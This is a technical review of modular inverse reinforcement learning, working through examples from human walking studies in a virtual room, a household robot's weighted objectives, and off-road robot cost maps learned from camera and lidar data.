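An example with two actions and two modules shows the difference. Suppose the weighted Q-values for left and right are 1 and 0 in the target module, and 0 and 1 in the obstacle module, with $\beta = 1$. Left and right both total 1, so the walker should take each half the time. In the product version, left has a probability of 0.73 in the target module and 0.27 in the obstacle module, which multiply to about 0.20. Right also gets 0.20, and the two products add up to 0.39 before rounding. The missing 0.61 is the probability that two independent walkers, each attending to one task, would go different ways, which a single walker can't do.

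The missing probability depends on the weights, so leaving it out biases the estimates. If the same two modules each have a Q-value of 1 for their own side before weighting, a demonstrator whose true weights are 0.7 for the target and 0.3 for the obstacle goes left about 60% of the time. Given unlimited data, the correct formula recovers those weights, but the product formula gives about 0.93 and 0.07.

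This example is extreme because the two tasks conflict at every step. If only one module distinguishes between the available steps, the two formulas give the same weights. The bias could be much smaller on a pavement with well-spaced objects. The simulation errors suggest that it was, assuming the code used the formula as printed. When Zhang and colleagues later fitted the model to people, they went back to a single denominator and said only that they had derived "a slightly different objective function".

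### What one step does to each task

The modular model assumes that a module's next state depends only on its own current state and the action:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_n P\left(s'^{(n)} \mid s^{(n)}, a\right)$$

Rothkopf and Ballard argue that this holds for navigation, and it nearly does on an open pavement. A step to the left changes the walker's position relative to the target, the obstacle and the path, and each change can be calculated without the others. The avatar's ability to walk through obstacles helps keep these calculations separate. A real bollard stops people, so whether a step brings them closer to a target can depend on where the bollard is.

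Another limitation, which Zhang and colleagues note, is that the 2013 model considers only the nearest object of each kind. When the walker passes one obstacle, another becomes the nearest, and the module's previous state doesn't indicate where that obstacle will be.

Random slips also break the formula, but less seriously. If the walker slips sideways on ice with probability 0.1, their position changes relative to all three objects at once. The formula treats this as three independent slips with a joint probability of 0.001. For a fixed sequence of steps, this error doesn't affect the expected total reward, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the parts are correlated.

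As evidence that people divide up tasks this way, Rothkopf and Ballard cite an experiment in which people made choices with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model with separate values for the two hands predicted the choices better than one with a single combined value, and activity in reward-related brain areas also matched the separate values. Walking is a harder case because each step has to serve every task, whereas each hand could make its own choice.

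### When separate values don't add up

Competition for that single step causes problems even if the tasks move independently. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give an example that is easy to adapt to a walker on a pavement. The walker stands between a blue target on the left and a green one on the right. Each target is one step away and worth 10, and the walk ends when the walker reaches either. The discount factor is 0.8, and each colour has its own module.

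Going left is worth 10 in the blue module and nothing in the green one. Waiting for one step is worth 8 in both, because the blue module's Q-value is based on the agent going left next and the green module's is based on it going right next. Waiting totals 16, compared with 10 for going left, so the agent waits. Because the totals are the same at every step, it waits forever and earns nothing.

The general problem is that each module's Q-value assumes the best future for that module alone, and these futures may be incompatible:

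$$\sum_n \max_a Q^{(n)}(s^{(n)},a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_n Q^{(n)}(s^{(n)},a)$$

Singh and Cohn had already shown in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* that the sum of the separate optimal values is only an upper bound on what an agent can achieve. The agent could reach that bound if it could choose a different action for each task, but it must use one action for all of them, which can only lower the total. They simulated an agent that looks for food while a predator chases it, and found that simply combining the solutions to the two tasks gave results well below the optimum.

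An agent that can't stand still may also fall into this trap. Laroche and colleagues point out that it can keep moving through a region of such states without ever reaching a goal. They prove that the trap can't arise if no action sets any task back by more than one lost turn. Navigation doesn't meet this condition, because every step towards one place takes the agent away from another.

The remedy is to calculate each module's Q-values for the policy that the whole agent follows. Russell and Zimdars (2003) show in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the sum of these Q-values leads to a globally optimal policy if each module learns with Sarsa, which updates a Q-value using the next action the agent takes. Q-learning, the more common choice, produces the overestimate because it uses the action that would be best for the module. In the example with two targets, Sarsa would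 lower the value of waiting because its updates would reflect that waiting leads to more waiting.

This remedy doesn't fit well with the shortcut that makes modular IRL fast. The whole agent's policy depends on all the weights. If the weight on obstacles goes up, the agent takes different routes to its targets, which changes the target module's Q-values. A learner that calculates each module's Q-values once, for a reward of 1, and then only rescales them can't satisfy Russell and Zimdars's condition across a range of weights. Rothkopf and Ballard cite the Sarsa result, but in their simulations they solved each module separately. Sprague and colleagues, who trained their modules with Q-learning, said only that the sum of the modules' Q-values was approximately equal to the joint Q-value.

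The small state spaces are another problem. Laroche and colleagues prove that Sarsa modules together are equivalent to Q-learning on the whole problem, but only if each module receives the full state. On the simulated pavement, meeting that condition would bring back the 1.77 million states. If a module receives only part of the state, the agent's behaviour depends on information the module lacks, and Laroche and colleagues have no general guarantee that learning will converge. Separate values are still useful to engineers, though. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build them into actor–critic algorithms, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, and use them to help diagnose why an agent fails to learn.

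In IRL, an overestimate in the model causes an error in the inferred reward. If the blue target has a weight of $w$ and the green one $1 - w$, waiting is worth $0.8w + 0.8(1-w) = 0.8$ and going left is worth $w$. Someone who likes the two colours equally and happens to go left will appear to value blue at 0.8 or more, at least four times as much as green.

That conclusion is mistaken if the walker plans the route as a whole. If people instead add up values that they learned separately, they make the same overestimates as the model, and it describes them better than an optimal planner would. So modular IRL requires only that people use separate values, even if doing so isn't optimal. They seem unlikely to always do this, since people rarely get stuck between two shops. But they could well rely on something similar for quick decisions about where to step.

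### Is a collision a cost or a prohibition?

A weight on obstacles implies that a large enough reward would justify stepping on one. In the first pavement example, stepping on an obstacle subtracted 8 from the total reward and reaching a target added 10, so a walker with no way round should step on the obstacle to reach the target. This may describe someone in a virtual room, where the obstacles are coloured cubes, but a person pushing a pram towards a busy road probably wouldn't walk into traffic for any reward.

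Demonstrations without collisions do little to distinguish a large collision penalty from a ban on collisions. Suppose a walker can avoid an obstacle by taking a detour with a penalty of 1, and does so 20 times out of 20. With $\beta = 1$ and a collision penalty of $c$, the walker takes each detour with probability $1/(1 + e^{1-c})$. The probability of all 20 detours is then 8% if $c$ is 3, 87% if $c$ is 6, and 100% if collisions are forbidden. The record is strong evidence against a penalty of 3 but hardly distinguishes a penalty of 6 from a ban.

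More walks of the same kind would slowly raise the lower bound on the collision penalty. Longer detours would raise it faster, because a walker who goes 12 steps out of their way probably considers a collision worse than 12 extra steps. Finding an upper bound requires a walker who accepts a collision, or at least a real risk of one, to avoid something worse, and safe demonstrators rarely do this.

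Weights that sum to 1 represent prohibitions poorly. For collisions to outweigh everything else, the weight on obstacles has to approach 1, which pushes the other weights towards 0. With weights of 0.98 on obstacles and 0.01 each on targets and the path, and $\beta$ fixed at a moderate value, the model predicts that the walker will be nearly indifferent to targets even when there are no obstacles nearby. No set of weights fits well for someone who never hits an obstacle and always heads for the targets.

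A learner could instead remove colliding steps from the available actions and fit the weights to the remaining choices. The targets and the path would then keep sensible weights. But an accidental collision would have zero probability, so the learner would need to allow for accidents.

### Choices that no weights explain

A weighted sum can't represent some preferences. Suppose three routes lead to the same gate. One passes 10 targets and stays off the path, one crosses 10 slabs of path and passes no targets, and a mixed route has 4 of each. With a weight of $w$ on targets and $1 - w$ on the path, and ignoring discounting, the routes score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever $w$ is, one of the first two routes scores at least 5, so the mixed route never scores highest, even if it is the one a person prefers.

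But a person could reasonably prefer the mixed route because they want a few targets and some time on the path. If they take it every day, the best-fitting weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, those weights give the mixed route a probability of only 16% and each extreme route 42%, so the learner would treat a consistent preference as repeated mistakes. If the mixed route had 6 of each instead, equal weights would explain the choice.

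A weighted sum also can't represent a walker who wants three targets but not a fourth, or one who cares about staying on the path only when there is traffic. The learner could handle these cases by adding variables to a module's state, such as the number of targets collected so far or the distance to the nearest car. Each added variable multiplies the number of states in that module, so adding several would undo much of the reduction in states that justified using modules.

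### Weights for a household robot

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, CVPR 2024) presents a way to infer such weights for a simulated robot that searches a house for an object using a colour camera. The robot has five objectives: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and staying safe by avoiding collisions and places where it could get stuck. Someone with a sleeping child might put most of the weight on safety, while someone in a hurry might put it all on finishing quickly.

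The team trained one neural network to act under any weights. At the start of each training episode, they drew a random set of weights that summed to 1, gave it to the network as an input alongside the camera image, and rewarded the robot with the weighted sum. After training, they froze the network. To infer a person's weights from a demonstration, they looked for the $w$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

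$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; w)$$

They ran gradient descent on the negative of this sum from several starting points and averaged the results.

Like the modular method, this method does the heavy computation in advance and leaves only a few numbers to fit. It trains the network on the whole weighted reward rather than adding up separately learned Q-values, so the network has to handle conflicts between objectives directly. The drawback is a long training run of 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses. The likelihood also describes how this particular network acts under given weights, so the method could infer the wrong weights for a person who steers the robot more skilfully, or just differently.

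Hwang and colleagues compared demonstrations with two other sources of information. In one, people chose between two recorded trajectories or two groups of them. In the other, they wrote an instruction that ChatGPT converted into weights. The team measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights set by human experts, where 1 means the proportions match exactly. Five participants then saw a scenario with two trajectories, one generated for that scenario and one for a different scenario, and picked the more suitable trajectory. Chance would give a win rate of 0.5.

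| Source of the weights | Amount | Cosine similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Choices between single trajectories | 50 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Choices between groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Choices between groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

The similarity of 0.707 from one demonstration may be less impressive than it sounds. A learner that ignores the demonstration and guesses equal weights scores 0.80 if the expert gives one objective four times the weight of each of the others, and 0.45 if the expert puts all the weight on one objective. The experts' weights emphasised one or two objectives in each scenario, so how much the demonstration helped depends on how strong that emphasis was. The win rate of 0.556 suggests that it helped only a little. Comparing groups of two trajectories worked best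 on both measures, perhaps because a difference in priorities is easier to see across several trajectories than in one.

Hwang and colleagues assume that a person's preferences are linear and fixed over time, and leave other kinds to future work. Their method would therefore have the same trouble as the modular method with a walker who prefers the mixed route.

Reward weights are hard to infer from demonstrations partly because different weights can produce almost the same behaviour. Hwang and colleagues suggest this as one reason the weights inferred from demonstrations were so even. In their tests, when they gave speed four times the weight of each other objective, the robot's episodes lasted 51.8 steps on average and it found the object 56% of the time. When they favoured safety instead, the episodes lasted 51.9 steps and it succeeded 50% of the time. Its speed score was identical, and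 its safety score rose only from 0.77 to 0.83. A robot that stops early saves time and also has fewer chances to hit anything, so a learner watching one short episode would struggle to tell whether the demonstrator wanted speed or safety.

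## Estimating the rewards of people walking through a virtual room

Zhang and colleagues fitted a modular model to data from 25 undergraduates walking across a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. A curved path led over the floor to a green disk, where the trial ended. Twelve targets and 12 obstacles floated at random positions, and each vanished when someone walked into it.

The experimenters tried to change what people valued by instruction alone, without paying them for targets. They asked people to follow the path (task 1), to follow it and avoid obstacles (task 2), to follow it and collect targets (task 3), or to do all three (task 4). A relevant target set off a fanfare and a relevant obstacle a buzzer, while irrelevant objects made a soft pop. Everyone did tasks 1 to 4 in order, with four trials of each and a new layout every time, for a total of 400 walks.

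A collision only set off a buzzer, so people sometimes accepted one, and those collisions give a learner some evidence about how large the collision penalty can be. *Control of gaze while walking* (Tong, Zohar and Hayhoe, 2017) describes the experiment that supplied the data. In its analysis of 12 participants, people who only had to follow the path hit about three of the 12 obstacles and collected about four of the 12 targets.

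### Reward times distance

The 2013 algorithm solved a small planning problem for each module. Zhang and colleagues doubted that people do anything like this on entering an unfamiliar room, so they used a formula that a walker could evaluate on the spot:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_n \sum_m r^{(n)} \left(\gamma^{(n)}\right)^{d(s^{(n,m)},\,a)}$$

Here $n$ runs over the three modules and $m$ over the objects in each, and $d$ is the walker's distance from the object after taking step $a$. All targets share one reward $r$ and one discount factor $\gamma$, and all obstacles share their own. The model represents the path as a series of waypoints that disappear once visited, much like small targets. It includes every object of each kind, whereas the 2013 model included only the nearest.

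The walker chooses among 16 directions, 22.5 degrees apart. The floor is divided into a grid of cells 0.572 m wide, about the length of a step taken while wearing the headset. Zhang and colleagues chose this size because it gave the best results, though they report that any size close to a human stride worked fairly well.

Their average estimates for task 4 can show how the formula settles a decision. A target has a reward of 0.180 and a discount factor of 0.768. An obstacle has −0.422 and 0.679. Suppose an obstacle stands two cells ahead and a target six cells ahead, directly behind it, and the walker can go straight on or turn 45 degrees to the left. With distance measured in cells, a step of one cell gives:

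| Step | Obstacle's contribution | Target's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | −0.422 × 0.679^1.00 = −0.287 | 0.180 × 0.768^5.00 = 0.048 | −0.238 |
| 45 degrees left | −0.422 × 0.679^1.47 = −0.239 | 0.180 × 0.768^5.34 = 0.044 | −0.195 |

Turning is better because it moves the walker noticeably further from the obstacle and loses only a third of a cell of progress toward the target. The target's reward would have to be almost 12 times larger for going straight to score higher in the model. These published rewards are rescaled to add up to 1, so they rank the options but don't give their probabilities.

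With only these two objects in the room, turning around would score even higher, at −0.10, because the obstacle repels the walker more strongly than the target attracts them. In the full model, the waypoints draw the walker forward.

### Is it really a discount factor?

Zhang and colleagues justify letting the discount factor differ between people and tasks by citing evidence that it varies with serotonin levels and that different brain circuits predict rewards over different time scales. They called the underlying quantity a planning horizon in a 2017 talk, *Modeling Sensorimotor Behavior through Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Discount Factors*, but described it as a degree of impulsiveness in the summary of their 2018 preprint.

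Both descriptions make sense for targets, but neither fits obstacles well. The formula gives the value of heading straight for an object, which would be an odd thing to do with an obstacle. If an obstacle module planned ahead, its plan would include swerving at the last moment, so every step short of a collision would have a value of zero. In the 2018 model, however, obstacles repel the walker from a distance. Zhang and colleagues note the resemblance to artificial potential fields, an older robotics method in which goals attract and obstacles repel. An obstacle's discount factor therefore measures how early someone starts to veer away, which could reflect caution or uncertainty about where the obstacle is.

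The discount factors may be easier to read as distances. With the average estimates for task 4, an obstacle's influence halves every 1.0 m, a target's every 1.5 m, and a waypoint's every 6.0 m. Gaze data give some independent support for the finding that the path influences people from farther away. Tong and colleagues found that people began looking at the path from about 3 m away, but at targets and obstacles from only 1.7 or 1.8 m.

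### Fitting six numbers

For each person and task, the learner has to estimate three rewards and three discount factors. It scores the recorded steps with a softmax over the total Q-values:

$$\log L = \sum_t \left[ Q(s_t,a_t) - \log \sum_a e^{Q(s_t,a)} \right]$$

The randomness parameter is fixed at 1, so the size of the rewards determines how consistent the choices are. The sum over $a$ is a single joint denominator, which avoids the bias that separate denominators for each module can cause.

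If the discount factors are known, each $\gamma^d$ is a constant and $Q$ is a weighted sum of the rewards. The log-likelihood then has no false peaks, so a standard optimiser will find the best rewards. This no longer holds when the discount factors must also be estimated, because they are raised to powers. But they all lie between 0 and 1, so Zhang and colleagues could try a grid of values, fit the rewards at each grid point and keep the best combination. With steps of 0.05, for example, three discount factors would give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. Each further module would multiply that number by 20, so the method suits a small number of tasks.

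Different combinations of reward and discount factor can give an object the same value at a given distance. Two cells away, an object with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 contributes 0.25, as does an object with a reward of 0.39 and a discount factor of 0.8. The learner can separate reward from discount factor only with data on choices at several distances, which a room with 24 scattered objects should provide. In simulations on a grid resembling the room, the method recovered the true values accurately when it had enough data.

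Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty that could push the rewards of ignored modules to zero. The best penalty strength was close to zero, presumably because there were only three modules.

Each walk gave about 100 samples. For each test, the learner used about 300 samples from three of a person's four walks under one instruction, then predicted the fourth. The test walk always had a new layout, so a memorised route would not have helped.

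Those 300 samples probably contain less information than 300 separate decisions. Tong and colleagues report average trial times of 19 to 28 seconds, or about one sample every quarter of a second, which is less time than a step takes. The likelihood nevertheless treats each sample as a new choice. People also tend to keep moving in the same direction, as *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* reports from people's moves in a map-based game. The 2018 model has no term for this tendency, so the learner could attribute some of it to the reward of whatever lies ahead.

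### What people seemed to value

The estimated rewards were consistent with the instructions people received. Obstacles counted for more when people had to avoid them, and targets counted for more when people had to collect them. The path had a relatively high reward in every task, and its discount factor stayed close to 1, perhaps because every task involved crossing the room.

The estimated reward for obstacles stayed somewhat negative even when they were irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people carried over a habit of avoiding real obstacles. Tong and colleagues' counts of the objects people touched are consistent with this. Targets and obstacles were equally common and randomly placed, so someone indifferent to both should touch about as many of each, but people whose only task was to follow the path touched more targets. The difference was statistically reliable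 but only about one object per walk, and a slight attraction to targets would explain it equally well.

The most interesting result concerns how the values combine. Zhang and colleagues took the obstacle estimates from task 2 and the target estimates from task 3, averaged the path estimates from both, and rescaled the rewards. They then compared these figures with estimates from task 4, where people did everything at once:

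| | From tasks 2 and 3 | From task 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Target reward | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Obstacle reward (size) | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Path reward | 0.408 | 0.398 |
| Target discount factor | 0.773 | 0.768 |
| Obstacle discount factor | 0.689 | 0.679 |
| Path discount factor | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Five of the six differences are smaller than the standard errors of the estimates, which are 0.017 to 0.031 for the rewards and 0.006 to 0.019 for the discount factors. The exception is the path's discount factor, which differs by 0.008, slightly more than its standard error of 0.006. Such close agreement would be surprising if people recomputed their priorities from scratch for each combination of tasks.

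But these are averages over 25 people, who varied a good deal. The standard error of 0.017 on the target reward in task 4 implies a standard deviation of about 0.085, nearly half the average. The averages could match even if many people's values shifted between tasks in opposite directions. A stricter test would use each person's values from tasks 2 and 3 to predict that person's walks in task 4.

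The agreement also holds only for objects that mattered to the task, as Zhang and colleagues found that the rewards for irrelevant objects were not stable. Tong and colleagues saw other signs that the tasks affect one another. Instructing people to avoid obstacles raised their average number of looks at targets from under 5 to about 7.5, and they collected slightly more targets. Instructing them to collect targets made them slightly better at avoiding obstacles. These changes are small enough that separate modules remain a good approximation, but the modules are not fully independent.

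### Predicting the next walk

Zhang and colleagues first checked the model by eye. They gave a simulated walker a person's estimated values, ran it through the room many times with softmax choices, and plotted the routes. The person's real route usually ran where the simulated routes were densest. Where the simulated routes split, for example to pass an obstacle on either side, the person had taken one of the branches.

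For a numerical test, they put the model in the person's position at each step and measured the angle between the direction it ranked highest and the direction the person took. Random guessing would average 90 degrees. They compared the full model with versions that fixed all the discount factors at the same value, and with one that fitted the discount factors but set the reward of every relevant module to 1 or −1 and the others to 0. They also tried Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, which doesn't divide the problem into modules. The average errors in degrees were:

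| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Discount factors fixed at 0.1 | 31.7 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 41.4 |
| Discount factors fixed at 0.5 | 21.5 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Discount factors fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Unit rewards | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Full model | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

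The full model beats Bayesian IRL by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence that people's minds are modular. Bayesian IRL had to learn about an enormous state space from a few hundred samples, and Zhang and colleagues had to use an approximation to do even that. A fairer comparison would be with a model that assigns reward only to targets, obstacles and the path, and plans for all three together. A steering model with attractive and repulsive forces would also have been a useful comparison, because the full model's formula is so similar.

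The unit-reward model is a much stronger baseline. It does slightly better than the full model on the path-only task and about as well when obstacles are added. The path-only result was almost inevitable, because the unit-reward model rewards only the path on that task, and changing the size of a single reward doesn't change which direction is best. The full model can also use the leftover obstacle and target rewards there, but they didn't reduce its error. The angular measure therefore provides no evidence that people were still avoiding irrelevant obstacles.

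The tie on the second task is probably because the fitted rewards for obstacles and the path are nearly equal in size, at least in task 4, so setting both to 1 loses very little accuracy. The fitted reward for targets is less than half the path's, and on the two tasks that involve collecting targets, the full model has a lower angular error, by 3.0 degrees on one and 2.2 on the other. The 2.2-degree difference is only about one and a half times the combined standard error. Angular error therefore provides some evidence that a target matters less than a waypoint, but very little evidence about the other weights.

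The models are easier to distinguish by their object counts. The simulated walker crossed the whole room by itself, and Zhang and colleagues counted the targets it collected and the obstacles it hit. The full model came closest to the human counts across the four tasks. The unit-reward model's behaviour changed in the right direction with each instruction, but the model was less accurate.

The two measures also rank the fixed discount factors differently. At 0.99, the angular error is almost as low as the full model's, but the number of objects the walker hits doesn't change with the instructions as it should. At 0.1, the angular error is far worse, but the counts change properly. The counts are the more relevant test of what people value, because a model can choose nearly the right direction at most moments and still get wrong the few decisions that determine whether someone picks up a target.

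### What the walkers saw

The learner used object positions rather than images and had no record of where people looked. According to Zhang and colleagues, close to half of all fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) fell on neither the path nor an object. Tong and colleagues put the share at about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues infer that people also used vision for other purposes, which had little influence on their route. That is possible, since the model predicts routes fairly well without including those purposes. But Tong and colleagues suggest that some of these looks help people search for objects, take in several at once with peripheral vision, or learn the layout of the room. Such looks would affect the route because people would use them to find out where things are. The 2018 model can't detect this effect because it takes the objects' positions as given.

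### Later studies of human movement

Whether the weights differ from person to person is a question for later work. Zhang and colleagues found significant differences in reward between people given the same instruction, but Tong and colleagues cite earlier analyses of a similar task in which the values looked much alike across people. The 2018 comparisons don't resolve this, because none of them used one person's weights to predict another person's walk.

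Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and individual cost functions for arm movements. Fifteen people reached for a bar from five starting postures, and the learning algorithm weighted seven possible costs, such as joint acceleration and energy, with weights that could change during the movement. A cost function shared by everyone predicted joint angles about as well as a separate one for each person, and both had an average error of about 12.5 degrees across the five postures. (The paper's stated overall average of 11.2 seems to be a copying error, because it repeats the figures for a single posture from another analysis.) Reaching for a bar depends much less on personal preference than choosing between targets and a path, so the result may not carry over to walking, but it is a reason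 to include a shared model in the comparisons.

It is also unclear whether people discount the future at all when they walk. Carlisle and Kuo (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, used a different objective, the energy spent plus a fixed penalty for each second taken. They chose this objective in advance rather than inferring it from behaviour, and it predicted how people speed up and slow down over short walks. On the longest walk, the ten participants' peak speeds ranged from 1.21 to 1.78 m/s, but their speed curves had nearly the same shape once rescaled. A single number per person, the energy they would spend to save a second, could account for most of the difference. This supports the idea that people differ in how they value time, but not the exponential discounting in the 2018 model. Zhang and colleagues predicted only directions, so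 their results provide no evidence about speed.

Real terrain affects people's choice of path in ways that the virtual room left out. *Analysis of foothold selection during locomotion using terrain reconstruction* found that people crossing rough terrain took flatter paths than simulated alternatives, and turned to avoid large changes in height. Rothkopf and Hayhoe add that walkers accepted longer routes to stay on flatter ground, with the extra distance depending on their leg length. This looks like a trade-off that IRL could quantify, but the walkers' internal cost function is still unknown.

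Rothkopf and Hayhoe, both members of the 2018 team, list the study with other applications of IRL to human behaviour, including work on table tennis and on how people switch attention. They now favour methods that estimate both what a person perceives and what they value. Such methods have recovered perceptual uncertainty and movement costs in a controlled laboratory task, but as of October 2025 nobody had applied them to extended natural tasks such as walking through a cluttered room.

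Robotics researchers have also applied IRL to recordings of ordinary pedestrians. *Integrated decision-control for social robot autonomous navigation considering nonlinear dynamics model* uses positions logged every 0.4 seconds to learn a reward for a robot that moves among people. The pedestrians' destinations are often unknown in such data, whereas Zhang and colleagues knew where each walk would end. The aim is also different, because a robot's reward has to produce acceptable behaviour, but its values need not match anything in a pedestrian's mind.

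These studies make it more plausible that people trade off costs as they move, but none repeats the 2018 study's main result, that values estimated from simpler tasks add up to the values in a combined task. *LocoVR* (2024) provides better data for trying this, with more than 7,000 trajectories of pairs of people walking through over 130 virtual homes. A modular model of those walks would need at least one more module, for the other person.

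## Learning a reward map from camera images

A robot crossing a field has camera images and often readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, but no list of targets and obstacles. A neural network can learn features from this data while it learns the reward, so people don't have to choose them by hand. The network outputs a reward map, a bird's-eye-view map with a learned reward in each cell, which a path planner can use directly. Off-road researchers usually use the negative of this map, called a cost map.

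### A network in place of hand-made features

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed in 2015 how to train such a network. It uses a fully convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over a grid and outputs a grid of the same size. With filters one cell wide, each cell's reward depends only on its own features. Wider filters also take in the surrounding cells, so gravel beside a steep drop can get a lower reward than gravel in a car park.

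The training signal is the gap in state visitation from maximum-entropy IRL, passed back through the network by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \left(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\right) \frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits cell $s$, $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often visits to that cell are expected under the current reward, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A linear reward is the special case of a network with one layer.

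A 3 by 3 grid is enough to illustrate one training step. A robot starts in the middle of the left column and has to reach the middle of the right column. Each move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally, so its only decision is which cell of the middle column to cross. In that column, one cell is paved, one has short grass and one has long grass. The network receives a single number for each cell, its greenness $x$. A hidden unit computes $h = \max(0, vx)$, and the reward is $r = wh$, with starting weights $v = 1$ and $w = -0.5$. The demonstrator crosses the paved cell.

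| Middle cell | Greenness | Reward before | Predicted visits | Demonstrated visits | Difference | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paving | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Short grass | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.55 |
| Long grass | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.11 |

The network first computes the rewards. The planner turns them into predicted visits, which here are proportional to $e^r$, and subtracts these from the demonstrated visits. The differences are then backpropagated through the network. The gradient for $w$ is the sum of each difference times $h$, or −0.42. The gradient for $v$ is the sum of each difference times $wx$, or 0.21. With a step size of 1, $w$ falls to −0.92 and $v$ rises to 1.21. The predicted probability of crossing the paving rises from 42% to 53%.

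The other six cells have a difference of zero, because every route visits the start and the goal once and no route touches the corners. But the corners' rewards can still change, because every cell shares the same two weights. A grey boulder in one corner would have a greenness of 0 and get the same reward as paving. The demonstration can't correct this, because neither the demonstrated route nor the predicted routes pass through that corner.

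The 2015 experiments all used artificial grids. In one of them, every cell was red or blue, and a cell's reward was positive if exactly four cells in the 3×3 block centred on it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and otherwise zero. A weighted sum of the nine cells' colours can't represent this rule. The network reconstructed the rewards accurately from 128 demonstrations, even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. It could also learn from the raw grid, without being given the colours of neighbouring cells as features, but it then needed more demonstrations.

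*Watch This* (2016) applied the approach to planning paths through cities. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) used it off-road in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*. They adapted the planning step to a vehicle that can't move sideways by giving it eight possible headings and limiting how it could turn. They also trained separate cost functions on different sets of demonstrations in scenes with holes and ditches. In one set, the driver avoided the ditches, and in two synthetic sets, an imaginary tougher vehicle drove across some or all of them. A cost map learned this way reflects what a particular driver and vehicle will accept, so it may not suit a different vehicle on the same ground. Their network used only lidar heights, and the vehicle's camera was there only so that people could see the scene.

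### From pixels to cells

A pixel shows the direction of an object but not its distance. *TerrainNet* (2023), a system for fast off-road driving, uses a neural network to estimate the depth of each pixel, from colour images with or without a depth camera. For a pixel $u$ columns to the right of the image centre, with depth $d$ and a camera focal length of $f$ pixels, the point lies

$$\text{ahead} = d, \qquad \text{right} = \frac{d\,u}{f}$$

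Suppose $f$ is 500 and a bush appears 100 pixels to the right of the centre at a depth of 10 m. The bush is 2 m to the right, so on a map with 0.4 m cells it belongs 25 cells ahead and 5 to the right. If the network overestimates the depth as 12 m, the bush ends up 30 cells ahead and 6 to the right, and the planner may route the vehicle through the bush's real position.

TerrainNet attaches a set of learned features to each point, projects the points onto the ground grid and combines those that land in the same cell. This step is differentiable, so an error computed on the grid can also train the part of the network that processes the images. Another network fills in the gaps and outputs maps of terrain type and height. TerrainNet solves the projection problem but does not learn a reward, because it converts these maps into costs with a hand-designed formula.

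*TravSUITE*, an off-road system by Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), takes the positions of points from lidar instead of estimating depth from images. It calculates which pixel shows each lidar point and copies the image features from that pixel. The camera therefore contributes only appearance, and the map still depends on lidar for its geometry.

The image features come from visual foundation models, which are large image networks whose features researchers reuse for other tasks. One model compares each part of the image with written terrain labels and produces 16 scores. Another supplies more general features, which the system compresses to 32 numbers. Nobody has to label images of the test site. *CREStE* (2025) also uses such models, but trains its own image-to-map network to reproduce their outputs.

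TravSUITE stores the features in a three-dimensional grid, 100 m on each side and 20 m high, and updates it as the vehicle moves. The system deletes cells marked as solid if laser beams keep passing through them. Height information helps under trees. In one test scene, a network given the three-dimensional grid correctly assigned a low cost to the trail beneath a low canopy, while a version given a flat map treated the trail as an obstacle.

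Some of the ground is always hidden, for instance behind a bush, and lidar readings become sparse at high speed. To train a network to fill in the missing cells, Triest and colleagues use the rest of the recorded drive, since the vehicle may have a clear view behind the bush a few seconds later. They build a fuller map from the whole recording, leave out cells that the vehicle never saw from within 10 m, and train the network to predict this map from the sensor data collected up to that moment. The network can learn only what usually lies behind a bush, so its prediction for a particular bush may be wrong.

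### Risk-aware cost maps

The boulder problem remains after the map is filled in, because a network can still make confident but wrong predictions about terrain it has rarely seen. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained 16 networks on the same driving data and measured how much their predictions differed. They combined the 16 costs for each cell with *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average of the costs above a chosen quantile. At a level of 0.75, this is the average of the four highest.

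For example, suppose 12 networks give a patch of tall grass a cost of 1 and the other four give it 5, while all 16 give a bumpy trail a cost of 2.5. The average cost of the grass is 2, so a planner that uses averages drives through it. The CVaR of the grass is 5, so a planner that uses CVaR takes the trail. CVaR protects only against mistakes that the networks don't share. If all 16 mistake a boulder for gravel and give it a low cost, its CVaR is low too.

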